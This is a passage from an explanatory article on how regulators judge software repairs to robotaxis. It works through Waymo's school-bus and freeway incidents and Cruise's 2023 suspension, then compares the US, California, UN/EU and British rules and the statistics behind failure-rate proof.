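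One of the later violations had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children in Austin. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote employee in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

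A software change that stops the car from trying to avoid blocking the bus could not have prevented this failure, because the system could not classify the scene confidently and the person it relied on misclassified it. Such a case should count as a failure when a regulator decides whether to re-approve the whole service, since the children at the bus stop faced the same danger, but not when the test is whether one fault was repaired. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August release, they also had some other cause.

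Waymo and the Austin school district collected data together on "various light patterns and conditions", a company spokesperson told The Independent. This is a sensible way to improve the software, but once Waymo has trained its network on those buses, it needs to test the network on other buses to show that it has improved.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's remedy for school bus safety violations was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents took place after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

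How much Waymo's record since March shows depends on how many school buses its cars have met. In January, Waymo said they met thousands a week. At an assumed 2,000 a week, the 12 citations of the previous autumn came from about 14,000 encounters, or roughly one in 1,200. About 20 school weeks since March would add 40,000 encounters without a citation, which puts the upper bound on the citation rate at 1 in 13,000, around a tenfold improvement. But a citation requires a camera on the bus and a police force that acts on the recording, so the true failure rate could be higher in both periods. Waymo could resolve this uncertainty by publishing its encounters and failures for each software version.

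### Losing part of a licence

An authority can also withdraw approval for only some conditions until the developer repairs a fault. Waymo restricted its own cars in this way in May 2026, when it stopped using freeways after its cars drove into closed construction zones. According to NHTSA, a recall in June listed the restriction as a temporary remedy while Waymo developed new software. An earlier recall, for driving into floodwater, similarly tightened limits on the weather in which the cars could operate. This kind of restriction needs no statistical proof, because a car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a freeway construction zone.

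Lifting a restriction requires proof. Waymo began to return to freeways at the end of July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from all the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway rides in every other market too.

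The three cars' failures on Route 101 should probably count as one, because the cars ran the same software in the same place. Their failures are no more independent than errors on successive frames of the same truck.

Before its driverless cars can return to freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that they detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). It is reasonable for the DMV to ask about more than construction zones, because an earlier repair failed. The department's announcement does not specify a number of encounters or a maximum failure rate. Waymo can collect some of the evidence on freeways, where its cars are still allowed with trained drivers behind the wheel.

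On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car, so it pulled over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Its two main reasons were that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV set no end date and said it would restore the permits only when Cruise had completed a list of steps to the DMV's satisfaction.

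After a crash, Cruise recalled 950 cars to update the software that responds to collisions. It estimated that, without the update, a similar crash could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one crash per 10 million miles, showing an improvement on the road would take 30 million miles without such a crash, several times as far as the company's cars had ever driven without a driver. The evidence therefore had to come from simulation, track tests and analysis of the software.

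The DMV also suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the company had withheld part of a recording, and no failure rate could resolve that. An authority gets nearly all its evidence about a repair from the company that did the repair, so a company that has withheld evidence must first restore trust in its reports. Cruise resumed testing with human drivers in 2024, but General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December. Cruise never regained the permits, so nobody found out what evidence would have been enough.

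### The rules in late 2026

The law differs most on whether anybody outside the company has to approve an update before the cars receive it.

| | Approval before use | Software updates | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | None; makers certify their own vehicles | No approval | Recall, then possibly a recall query |
| California | Permits for testing and deployment | Changes to the approved operating domain need approval | Limits on place, speed, weather or fleet size; suspension |
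| UN and EU rules | Type approval by a national authority | Approval extended first if the update affects what it covered | Corrective measures, recall or withdrawal |
| Britain, under the 2024 Act | Authorisation of each system | Must continue to meet the authorisation requirements | Fines, changed terms, suspension or withdrawal |

American federal law responds to failures after they occur. A company that finds a safety defect must report and repair it, but the company judges whether the repair is good enough unless NHTSA reopens the question. In the school-bus case, NHTSA took almost a year to do so. In its chronology, Waymo mentions "successful validation" of the update and decisions by two internal committees, but no outside test before or after. The federal government may take a larger role. According to Fischer, the Secretary of Transportation asked Congress in July for mandatory safety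 management systems and a pilot programme that would override state laws. Depending on its terms, such a programme could remove powers like the one California used in November.

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that require a more rigorous safety case and leave in place the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The California DMV can impose targeted limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. These notices will give the state a count of failures that does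 not depend on the company, but not a count of encounters.

The rules also set a minimum test distance, which Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives as 50,000 miles for each level of driverless authorisation and 500,000 for heavy trucks. If a car met one emergency vehicle per 100 miles, it would have about 500 encounters in 50,000 miles, and handling all of them correctly would show a failure rate below 0.6%. That is a fair entrance test, but too short to detect an update that raises the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A car with the worse version would still have a 61% chance of completing the distance without a failure.

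The UN rules come closest to re-licensing after each change. Regulation No. 156 requires a manufacturer to have a certified process for managing updates and to determine whether each one affects anything the original approval covered. If it does, the authority must extend the approval before the cars receive the update. EU Regulation 2022/1426 adds requirements for fully automated vehicles, including an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from cars in service. The weakness is that the manufacturer first decides whether an update affects the approval. Waymo's August release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions, and its engineers did not foresee any effect on its behavior around school buses. A manufacturer in Europe could make the same mistake in good faith and class a dangerous update as minor.

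Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds automated vehicles to the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver and keeps a named company responsible for each system after authorisation. The government can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Giving the government false or misleading safety information can be a crime, which would be directly relevant to a case like Cruise's. The government plans to bring the main scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

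Requiring approval before every update would delay urgent repairs. Waymo took 18 days to get its school-bus update onto every car after deciding to release it, and a month's wait for official approval would have left the faulty version on the road during the school term. A better rule would let a company restrict its cars or release an urgent repair at once, as long as it reported the change the same day. To regain permission to drive on certain roads or in certain conditions, the company would first have to pass a test on encounters its engineers had never seen, with the number of encounters and permitted failures fixed in advance.
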